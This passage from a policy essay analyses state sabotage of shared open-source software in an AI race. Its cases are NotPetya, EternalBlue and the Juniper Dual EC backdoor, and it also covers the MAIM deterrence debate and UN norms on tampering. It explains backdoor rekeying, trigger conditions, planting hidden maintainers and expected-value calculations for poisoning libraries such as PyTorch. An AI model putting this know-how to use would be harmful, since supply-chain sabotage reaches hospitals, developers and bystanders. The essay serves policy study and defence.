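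Restricting the best models would not preserve the secret for long either. Lbath and colleagues estimate that models with downloadable weights match closed models' scores on security tests about eight months later. In Anthropic's comparison, one such model, the Chinese GLM 5.3, developed working attacks in 12% of its attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. This was only four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos. Both sides can therefore use capable tools to search the software they share, and so can independent researchers with no interest in keeping the result secret.

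A leading AI laboratory is an unusually difficult target because it has the strongest models, the chips to run them and a complete list of its own dependencies. Vendors, who also know their own code well, seem to have gained most from AI search so far. CVE records they issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while those from outside researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. But a laboratory has to choose to use these advantages on other people's code. OpenAI had not finished introducing a minimum age for new packages when the TanStack attack came, and searching every dependency for subtle errors is a much larger job.

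## When hidden weaknesses harmed their makers, and what that means for an AI race

Planted code can harm the country that planted it, either by accident or because a rival uses it against that country. Two older cases, neither of them an attack on open-source AI software, show how governments have lost control of hidden weaknesses despite precautions. In 2017, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine spread partly through a stolen American tool and damaged companies around the world, including Russian ones. In 2012, intruders at the American company Juniper Networks altered a random number generator that many experts think contained an American backdoor, apparently so that they could use the backdoor themselves.

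### NotPetya

The 2017 attack began in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies use for tax reporting. The security company ESET (2017) found a backdoor in three updates that M.E.Doc released between April and June that year. ESET thought the attackers almost certainly had the program's source code. The backdoor communicated only with M.E.Doc's own update server and hid its messages in routine checks for new versions.

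Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official identification number. The backdoor collected these numbers, so its operators could tell exactly which companies had an infected copy. It also let them send commands to the infected machines, so they apparently could have attacked a few chosen companies and left the rest alone.

On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, which encrypted the data on each computer it reached and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The ransom demand was a pretence, because the attackers kept no record of the codes needed to recover the data. NotPetya also copied itself from one computer to the next, spreading from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies through internal networks to their offices in other countries. The attackers could identify the companies where it started, but that did not help them control where it spread.

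Russian companies were among the victims. Fortune's *These Are the Known Targets in the Petya Ransomware Attack So Far* (2017) lists the oil company Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and some banks, and reports that the lender Home Credit had closed all its Russian branches. Rosneft and Evraz said the attack had not affected their output, so the known harm to Russia was modest. When Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, the Russian government pointed to the infected Russian computers in denying responsibility, according to Fortune (2018).

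Estimates of the total damage vary because they count different things. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the costs to eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia, from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. It also estimates the profits lost by those companies' customers, many of whom had to wait for goods or deliveries. An early draft put the customers' losses at $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020), but the revised estimate is less than half that.

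| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Costs of the eight companies |
| $7.3 billion | Lost profits of their customers, in the revised version |
| $10 billion | A widely quoted total for all damage, which Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats |

Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an ESET figure that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. This probably refers to infected computers, because if it referred to money, the eight foreign companies' $1.8 billion would be at most a fifth of the direct cost, and Ukraine would have lost at least $7 billion, or roughly 6% of its annual output. Much of the financial harm evidently fell on countries that were not the target.

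### The American tool that helped it spread

NotPetya moved between computers partly with EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The NSA had found the flaw, not planted it, and kept it secret for about five years while using it to collect intelligence. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept the tool. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* quotes former employees who described those discussions to the Washington Post.

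People inside the NSA saw the danger to the United States. One former official said that if a target had discovered the tool and used it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable", according to International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* The agency seems to have accepted this risk to its own military for years, presumably because the intelligence was so valuable and because it would have been hard to protect every Windows machine in the department secretly.

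The Shadow Brokers, who also published the NSA list that mentions fast16, then obtained EternalBlue. After the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, according to an Ars Technica report republished by malware.news. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Companies had about three months to install the fix before the NotPetya attack, but many hadn't. Crosignani and colleagues note that some companies delay updates for fear of breaking their other software. NotPetya also stole administrators' passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter machines that had the fix.

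American victims included Merck, the food company Mondelez, a FedEx subsidiary and a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania. The NSA's tool helped a foreign military attack American companies, but it wasn't responsible for all of the victims' losses, because NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords. Nobody has published an estimate of how far NotPetya would have spread with passwords alone.

### Juniper's random numbers

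Juniper's NetScreen devices protected the networks of banks, telephone companies and parts of the US government. They also created virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let distant offices exchange data over the internet. A random number generator produced the encryption keys, so anyone who could predict its numbers could work out the keys and read the traffic.

From 2008 Juniper used a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains its weakness. The generator holds a secret number, s, and uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In each round, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as a random number. It also multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. As far as is publicly known, nobody can reverse this kind of multiplication to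 recover s.

However, whoever chose Q may know a number d such that P = d × Q. Each released number leaves out only a small part of s × Q, so a computer can recover the rest by trying just 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying s × Q by d then gives s × P, the next secret, from which that person can calculate every number that follows. The numbers still look random to anyone who doesn't know d.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strongly implied that the agency had designed Dual EC to be breakable. The NSA has not confirmed this. Juniper said at the time that its customers were safe because it used its own Q instead of the NSA's and passed the output through a second generator.

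Both statements were wrong. A programming error meant that the second generator never ran, and the laboratory that certified the product for government use missed it. By then Juniper was also no longer using its own Q, because somebody had broken into the company in 2012 and replaced it in the source code, along with the expected answer in a self-test. Matthew Green, one of the researchers on the Juniper paper, calls this "rekeying" the backdoor by changing 32 bytes, in a thread that Muffett reposted in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*.

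Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years and found the change in December 2015 during an internal code review. Testing the devices from outside could not have revealed it, because the old and new versions produced equally random-looking numbers. Juniper's first repair only restored the old Q. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press reported researchers' findings.

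### The evidence on who changed the number

Juniper told members of Congress in July 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted a mechanism the NSA first created, according to *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About 'Back Doors' in Tech Products* (Claims Journal, 2020). The company also wrote that the Dual EC generator had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Green told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the intruders did not break in through the generator, but that they apparently altered it once inside to spy (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*).

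The most detailed account of the intruders is Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which relies on an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. It reports that investigators blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The group stole the source code from an engineer's computer in 2012 and returned shortly afterwards to alter the code on a server where Juniper prepared new versions. Juniper noticed the theft at the time but not the alteration. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

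China was therefore probably responsible, but this has not been publicly proven. Two people had also told Reuters earlier that investigators blamed China, but they would not describe the evidence. Five years after the discovery, the US government had not published its own assessment. Bloomberg also dates a second change, a secret master password, to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found that password in a version they date to April 2013.

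According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and Juniper's engineers added it despite their doubts. But Juniper has never explained how it chose its original Q, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA or anyone else had the matching d. The intruders may have taken over a working American backdoor or turned a suspicious design into a usable backdoor for the first time. How much harm they did is also unclear, because no victim other than Juniper has come forward.

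OpenSSL, a free, open-source encryption library that millions of websites use, also included Dual EC at a sponsor's request, although not as the default. A government that helps write technical standards may therefore get a weakness into a public project without inventing a volunteer like Jia Tan. The maintainers would know where the code came from but could still miss the danger.

### How precautions against blowback fail

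An attacker can try to limit blowback with a secret key, a trigger condition or protection for its own copies of the software.

Intelligence agencies call a weakness that only they can exploit NOBUS, for "nobody but us". A secret key, such as the one that controlled the xz-utils backdoor, is meant to guarantee this. Thieves may steal the key, as they stole the EternalBlue exploit, but the Juniper intruders didn't need to. They altered an existing backdoor to work with a key of their own. Checkoway and colleagues point out that this took changing a single constant, whereas building such a backdoor from nothing would have required large and conspicuous changes. A planted backdoor therefore saves an opponent most of the work of making one.

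Rekeying would be harder in an open-source project if the change had to appear in the public source code. But a rival that took over a mirror, a container image or a maintainer's account serving mainly the attacker's country could put its own key into only the copies distributed that way.

Code that runs without commands needs a trigger condition like fast16's instead, and that condition may also match work in the saboteur's own country. A less obvious risk is that damage can spread from a correctly identified target, as it did with NotPetya. The M.E.Doc backdoor identified companies precisely, but the attackers couldn't tell from a company's identification number what its network was connected to. In AI, the damage could spread through the finished model. American developers build on Alibaba's Qwen models, so code that acted only inside Alibaba and made those models slightly worse would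 also harm the Americans who downloaded them.

An attacker may prefer to repair its own side's copies quietly, but some people on that side must know about the sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thirty engineers and officials share the secret and each has a 0.1% chance a month of giving it away. The chance that none of them does so in a year is 0.999^360, or about 70%. If the sabotage otherwise had a 50% chance of staying hidden for the year, that chance falls to 35%.

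The repair may also give the secret away. A protected laboratory runs something slightly different from the public release, and a new employee, a contractor or a cloud provider may ask why. Researchers identified Juniper's altered constant within days of the company's announcement, partly by looking at what the repaired versions changed. They knew there was something to find, which an attacker's colleagues would not. Still, if several laboratories in one country all avoided the same routine, the pattern would be recognisable.

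### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the considerations fit together, and the results are not predictions. A state plants code in a shared library. The code has a 50% chance of staying hidden long enough and, if it does, a 30% chance of working. If it works, it delays the rival by six months. The expected delay is 0.5 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.9 months.

The state's own laboratories use the library too. The sabotaged code has a 10% chance of malfunctioning there and delaying their work by six months, an expected delay of 0.6 months. Quietly protecting the laboratories removes this risk but lowers the chance that the sabotage stays hidden to 35%.

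| Invented example | No protection | Quiet protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying hidden long enough | 50% | 35% |
| Expected delay to the rival | 0.90 months | 0.63 months |
| Expected delay from an accident at home | 0.60 months | 0 |
| Expected change in the attacker's lead | +0.30 months | +0.63 months |

Quiet protection makes the attack less likely to succeed but doubles its expected value. With these numbers, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of staying hidden was at least about 17%. This result assumes that protection works completely. In practice, it might cover the three or four largest laboratories and miss a smaller one that later turned out to matter.

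The example also treats an accident in the attacker's own projects and public detection as separate events, but the accident could easily lead to detection. Engineers who lose months of work will look for the reason, and those who don't know about the sabotage will report what they find to the library's maintainers. An accident could therefore end the operation as well as delay the attacker's projects.

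Success is unlikely even though the plan's expected value is positive. With quiet protection, the code works in only 10.5% of cases (0.35 × 0.3) and is discovered too soon in 65%, so early discovery is about six times as likely as success. A government that dislikes public failure might therefore reject the plan.

### Why equal losses cancel in a race

Discovery delays both sides, because each has to remove the code, rebuild its software and check whether the fault affected models it has already trained. Each may also have to repeat part of a training run. The attacker's protected laboratories could skip much of this, but they would look suspicious if they did. If the clean-up takes each side half a month, a 50% chance of discovery gives each an expected delay of 0.25 months. If the attacker quietly protects its own laboratories and the chance of discovery is 65%, the expected delay is about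 0.33 months.

This is a loss for a company that only wants to build its product quickly. A state in a two-sided race may see it differently, because its lead does not change if both sides lose the same amount of time. The table adds the clean-up to the earlier example and measures the outcome in three ways.

| Expected change for the attacker | No protection | Quiet protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the rival | +0.30 months | +0.63 months |
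| The same, if the rival's delay counts for half as much as its own | −0.28 months | +0.15 months |
| Position against a third competitor that doesn't use the library | −0.85 months | −0.33 months |

The first row is the same as before the clean-up, so a state that cares only about its lead would not count the clean-up as a loss. Blowback therefore deters such a state less than you would expect from the damage at home. The second row describes a state that also wants AI for other benefits, such as a stronger economy or better medicine. For that state, an unprotected attack now has a negative expected value, and a protected one is worth much less.

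In the third row, the attacker loses either way. A competitor that uses other software gains on both the attacker and its target whenever they have to stop and clean up. This matters less if the race has only two serious contenders. Most shared libraries also have so many users that a third country would probably need to clean up too, though it might finish sooner if it had fewer models to check.

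Equal losses also require both sides to depend equally on the sabotaged software. If the clean-up delayed the attacker by a full month and the rival by half a month, the attacker's gain over the rival would fall from 0.63 to about 0.31 months with quiet protection, and from 0.30 to 0.05 without it. Lohn wrote in 2021 that the United States was among the countries with the most to lose from insecure AI, because it was among the most advanced in using it. Chinese companies now use AI widely too, and would find it about as hard as American companies to stop relying on PyTorch and Linux. The two countries' dependence probably differs more for individual libraries than it does overall.

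### Retaliation and harm outside the race

Retaliation delays only the attacker, so no matching delay to the rival offsets it. Suppose that, after a discovery, there is a 30% chance that the rival identifies the attacker and retaliates, setting the attacker back three months. With quiet protection, the expected delay is 0.65 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.59 months, which removes nearly all of the 0.63-month gain. Without protection, it is 0.45 months, and the attacker expects to end up behind where it started. A modest chance of retaliation therefore discourages the attack more than all the time lost to the clean-up.

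The 30% is hard to check against real cases. The United States took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. The White House then called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised international consequences. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, who are presumed innocent unless convicted. No government has publicly named the author of the xz backdoor. But a government can retaliate in secret on evidence it would never publish, so attackers may be less safe than the rarity of public accusations suggests.

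Sabotage can also do harm that has nothing to do with anyone's lead in AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* describes how NotPetya left Heritage Valley, the Pennsylvania hospital group, without its computer systems for heart patients, X-rays and surgery for about a week, and without its administrative systems for almost a month. A fault in Linux or a common Python package could reach hospitals and banks in the attacker's own country as well as the rival's, and the losses in one country would add to those in the other rather than offset them.

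The economic harm may also spread beyond the organisations that run the code. Customers of the companies hit by NotPetya lost about four times as much as the companies themselves. That ratio should not be applied to sabotage of AI training, because NotPetya stopped factories and deliveries outright, which a late or slightly worse model would not do. Crosignani and colleagues also found that the losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. This finding may be more relevant to AI, because many users of shared software have no practical alternative to it.

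They also found that customers became more likely to leave the suppliers that NotPetya had hit. Confidence in Dual EC fell too. NIST, the American standards agency, withdrew its support for the generator and told Bloomberg that it no longer fully trusted the assumptions behind the generator's security. If an American attack through PyTorch were exposed, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to move to Huawei's MindSpore or to a separate copy of PyTorch, and American companies would lose much of their influence over the software that Chinese projects run. If a Chinese attack were exposed, PyTorch's maintainers would have a reason to refuse the changes that Huawei needs for its Ascend chips.

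## Deterrence by sabotage and proposals to put shared software off limits

A state might gain from threatening sabotage if the threat alone persuades a rival to slow down. Code hidden in shared software is a poor threat, because a rival that learns about the code can remove it. Other proposals would have governments agree not to tamper with such software, but the existing international rules on tampering are voluntary and allow exceptions.

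### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly all kinds of mental work, it might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI, and that either outcome would endanger its rivals. The three therefore expected rivals to disable such a project before it finished, and thought this prospect could discourage states from racing to build superintelligence.

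The methods they had in mind range from "covert operations that degrade training runs" to physical damage, according to a passage quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They arranged these methods in an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side chances to back down. Planted code would belong near the bottom, below open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

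Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They argue that it therefore needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

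### Delay is easier than denial

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear weapons are almost certain to cause devastation, while cyberattacks might not stop an AI project. A state that doubts its attack would work cannot make a very convincing threat.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar case in more detail. It distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm unrelated to the project, from deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial. But developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference before the run ended and could resume from a copy of the model saved before the damage began. MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a rival without stopping it.

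MIRI's essay also describes exercises its author watched, in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and AI development slowed but continued on both. The sample is small, as the essay acknowledges, and the players' assumptions about sabotage may have been wrong.

Restarting from a saved copy would help less against a bad library than against an intruder, because the library would cause the same error again. Suppose a fault begins on day 10 of a training run, the engineers notice it on day 40, and they trace it to the library on day 60. They can restart from the copy saved on day 10, but they have lost 50 days. That is a serious loss in a close race, but it is only a delay, and the attacker cannot use the same code again. MIRI doubts that delays would deter a government that expected superintelligence to bring it world dominance.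 To deter such a government, a state might have to threaten broader punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat of sabotage can be useful even if the rival continues its project, because the rival would have to spend money and staff time on protection, leaving less for research. For software, this could mean examining every dependency or repeating part of a training run with a second version of a library. These checks add expense, but AI tools make some of them cheaper, and the checks also find accidental bugs that a laboratory would want to fix anyway.

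Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, then multiplies three estimates:

- a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless
- a 60% chance that China then acts
- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down

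These are personal judgements. They also cover actions as extreme as missile strikes and nuclear explosions, so the chance that sabotaged software alone would have this effect is lower.

### Threatening with a secret weapon

A threat can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks. An American general orders an attack before the Soviet Union announces the machine.

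*Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, by Lindsay and Gartzke, explains that nuclear powers can mostly advertise their weapons, but a state that reveals a cyber capability gives its opponents the chance to repair the weakness. The paper concludes that cyber operations are "better used than threatened". *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, Libicki's 2013 report for the American research organisation RAND, also observes that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of the possible reprisals, but cyber capabilities are hard to demonstrate.

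Code planted in an open-source project is especially easy to remove. A laboratory that learns of it can delete a few lines from its own copy within hours, whereas it may have to wait for a vendor to fix a flaw in a closed product. Even if a threat named only the library, the rival would know where to search.

Healey (2023), in the legal and security site Lawfare, thinks people exaggerate this difficulty, because attackers keep exploiting known flaws for years. Software users in general do leave known flaws in place, as the leftover containers with the xz backdoor showed. But a state that threatens a leading laboratory needs that laboratory to remain exposed, and a laboratory that has just been threatened would probably be among the first to act. The organisations still exposed a year later would mostly be bystanders, some of them in the attacker's own country.

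Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity "can be an asset" in deterrence. American generals have indicated that they might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons if it were destructive enough, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who may not know exactly what would cause a NATO country to shoot them down but are still more cautious than they would be if there were no such risk.

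In both examples, the uncertainty is about when a state would use weapons that everyone knows it has, the United States' nuclear missiles and NATO's fighter jets. With planted code, the rival would be unsure whether the weapon existed. The state that planted it could not be sure that it still worked either, since the rival might have quietly removed it. According to Mazarr, successful nuclear deterrence relied on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after being attacked. A navy can ask a submarine's crew whether its missiles are ready, but a state could check on code inside a rival's cluster only if the code sent a message, which might reveal it.

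### Relying on reputation

A state might avoid identifying its planted code by building a general reputation for such attacks. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, suggests revealing a single cyber capability to convince an opponent that the others exist. With shared software, the state would show its rival one real piece of planted code and let the rival worry about others.

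Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. A state with trusted contributors in many projects might be able to replace the sabotaged code it revealed. But revealing it would give the rival a strong reason to look for the rest, which the rival could easily counter once it found it.

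The demonstration could lead investigators to the state's other hidden code. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a state has hidden code in five libraries and reveals one piece. If each of the other four has a 5% monthly chance of discovery, there is about a 96% chance that at least one survives the next year. If the revelation sets off a search that raises the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 25%. This assumes that the discoveries are independent. In practice, investigators would also examine everything else the same contributor had written, as Collin did with Jia Tan's work on xz.

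Disclosing old operations could build a reputation for sabotage while sacrificing much less than disclosing current ones. The makers of the fast16 malware lost no current weapon when SentinelOne described it, because it was long obsolete. Antiy alleged that SentinelOne meant to advertise American power, and the disclosure could have had that effect whether or not SentinelOne intended it. But it would have shown only what the attackers could do to specialised programs on a victim's own computers in 2005, not that they could get code into PyTorch.

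A state could also claim sabotage that it had not carried out. Delaney suggests that China might put malicious code into American training runs "or claim that they have done so", and that either could stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive military work. A false claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove, because a search that finds nothing cannot prove that a large body of code is clean. However, it would become less convincing if nothing went wrong, and if it concerned a shared library, it would alarm the claimant's own developers too.

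It is also unclear whether a worried rival would abandon its AI project or keep going and check its software more carefully, which would mean giving up far less. Abandoning the project might not end the threat, because the hidden code would still be in the rival's systems. A threat deters only if it comes with some assurance that complying will prevent the harm, and an attacker would struggle to give that assurance about code it won't confirm exists.

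Using the code secretly would not necessarily warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can themselves serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line. But engineers may blame a bad result on an ordinary bug, as fast16's victims perhaps did. An attacker that wants its warning understood has to reveal that the damage was deliberate, and the rival would then start looking for the code.

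### Aiming at a project that does not exist yet

Getting code into a shared project can take years, so a state that wanted it ready for a crisis would have to start long beforehand, when the rival's dangerous project might have no staff, no cluster and no settled choice of software. Fast16's makers knew which programs their victims used and what kind of calculation they wanted to spoil, but someone planting code for a superintelligence project several years away would have to guess both.

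The code would also need to detect when the rival had gone too far. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because developers advance in small steps and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks has answered with an example, quoted by MIRI, of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which he calls an intelligence recursion. He expects that it would take months and that rivals could detect it. MIRI replies that AI systems will speed up research gradually, so even a well-informed government might struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line.

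Code inside a library would be even less able to detect whether a model is designing its successor or answering customers' questions, because a GPU performs much the same matrix multiplications in both cases. A trigger broad enough to affect any advanced AI project would also affect the attacker's own.

A backdoor that opens only with the attacker's private key, like the one in xz, would let the attacker choose a target later, but it would be of little use if the rival government isolated its most sensitive AI project from outside networks.

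The attacker could instead have someone become a trusted maintainer and do only honest work until the target is known. Until then, there would be no malicious code for anyone to find. Whether the code arrived in time would then depend on the adoption lag. A change in a fast-moving library might reach a project during a recursion that lasted many months, but a change to the Linux kernel probably would not. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a critic of MAIM who thinks the recursion could take days or weeks, and neither change would arrive that quickly. They respond that most projections give months to years. Even if it took that long, a cautious laboratory could stop updating its software when the critical work began.

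A hidden maintainer might therefore be useful for sabotage but would be a poor deterrent, because a rival that does not know about the maintainer has no reason to hold back, and one that does know will reject the maintainer's changes.

### Protecting AI projects and promising restraint

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for an American strategy to deter attacks on AI projects that is credible but flexible enough to work when it is unclear who carried out an attack. It warns that publicly designating AI assets as strategic targets could reveal their value and weakness, and so invite the attacks it was meant to prevent. This risk is smaller for open-source packages, since anyone can already see which ones the main frameworks install.

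Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, would replace MAIM with a strategy of restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, watch each other's programmes closely, and build systems that could withstand an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so neither side would face a single moment when it must strike or be dominated. He accepts that promises alone would not overcome the two countries' distrust.

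One of his arguments against MAIM applies less well to shared software. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, but one sabotaged release of a common library might reach hundreds of sites. His remedy is still relevant, because a laboratory with a second, independently written version of a critical routine could switch to it.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI development in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence under MAIM depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker protection at a data centre mainly helps the few governments able to attack it, whereas weaker protection for PyTorch or Linux would also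 help criminals and expose users who have no part in the race. A supporter of MAIM could therefore accept mutual vulnerability for data centres and still want shared software to be as secure as possible.

### Lohn's case for off-limits resources

Lohn warned in 2021 that the people who build AI had an unusually trusting culture, and that contributors to shared machine-learning tools could hide flaws that "lie dormant" until someone triggered them for sabotage. Google's TensorFlow had 2.5 million lines of code, and its developers had listed 34 security vulnerabilities from 2020. In 2019 researchers had found a flaw in NumPy, which most major frameworks use. The flaw let attackers run any code they liked and was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

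These were accidental flaws, but Lohn also described deliberate attacks on ordinary open-source packages. One of them resembled the later xz case. The volunteer behind event-stream, a JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week, grew tired of maintaining it and handed it to another volunteer in 2018. The new maintainer added code that stole bitcoin only when the package was running inside one particular wallet program, so this trigger condition limited the theft to a few of the package's many users.

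Lohn recommended that the United States start international talks about which shared resources should be off limits. His first candidates were datasets and models for self-driving cars, because weakening them would mainly endanger civilians. He thought an agreement might deter some attacks and would make it easier to justify a forceful response to the rest.

General-purpose software is harder to classify by its users, since the same release of PyTorch may serve a hospital, a weapons programme and a frontier laboratory. Negotiators could avoid this problem by protecting the public project, whoever uses it. A promise never to put hidden code into a public project would be much clearer than a limit on AI progress. It would also leave supporters of MAIM with other methods, such as breaking directly into a rival's cluster.

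Lohn advised against driving rivals off common platforms both because of blowback and because he wanted the United States to keep its leading role in making and distributing these tools, which would give it more reason to trust them. He cited computer chips as a warning, arguing that the country had lost confidence in its supply after losing its dominance in manufacturing them.

Some of Lohn's other advice could work against this aim. He urged defence and intelligence agencies to keep looking for new ways to attack shared resources, so that they could find weaknesses before an enemy did. That helps other users only if the agencies report what they find. The NSA knew of the flaw behind EternalBlue for years without reporting it. Lohn also proposed a repository of versions that the government had checked. If only Americans could use it, foreign developers might reasonably wonder whether it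 contained fixes missing from the public release.

### Existing rules against tampering

Governments have already agreed to a norm that covers planted code. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted 11 norms for the behaviour of states online. Under one of them, states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" and "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools and "the use of harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus that December.

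The norm's wording is weak. A state can claim to have taken reasonable steps, and "seek to prevent" is not a ban. The norm also does not define "harmful", so a government might argue that a backdoor that only it could use did no harm to the public. In 2021, a second group of experts, from 25 countries, was more specific and advised states to adopt measures that prohibit introducing harmful hidden functions into products.

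The norms are explicitly voluntary, and no UN body investigates or punishes violations. Russia's expert joined the consensus in 2015, and less than two years later Russian military hackers spread NotPetya through a Ukrainian company's software updates. American prosecutors later brought charges under American criminal law.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and technical experts, proposed a more direct rule in its 2019 final report. Under this rule, states and everyone else "should not tamper with products and services in development and production", or let others tamper with them, "if doing so may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The commission's members endorsed the rule as individuals, so it binds no government.

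The commission explained that it did not mean to forbid narrow operations, such as intercepting and altering a few devices for espionage or a criminal investigation. A state might claim the same exception for code in PyTorch that affected only one rival's training runs, but the claim would be unconvincing. The attacker would have altered a product that everyone receives and relied on a trigger condition to protect every user except the target. If the condition failed, the damage could spread widely, and the word "may" in the rule appears to cover that risk.

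Neither rule solves the problem of proving sabotage. Supporters of MAIM hope that inspectors will one day check what happens in data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja report early progress on the methods. An inspector might count a cluster's chips, but could not tell from a faulty line of code whether its author had written it by mistake or on purpose. A state that had promised not to plant code could submit errors that look like honest mistakes, and its rival might fix them without knowing that the state had broken its promise.

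A promise to report flaws would be somewhat easier to check. The UN norms already ask states to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. If the United States and China agreed to report any flaw they found in certain listed projects to the maintainers, each repair would appear in the public code, and either side could compare the other's reports with what its own AI tools had found. A government could still withhold its most useful discoveries, but separate searchers now often find the same bug within days, so the other side might report the flaw first.
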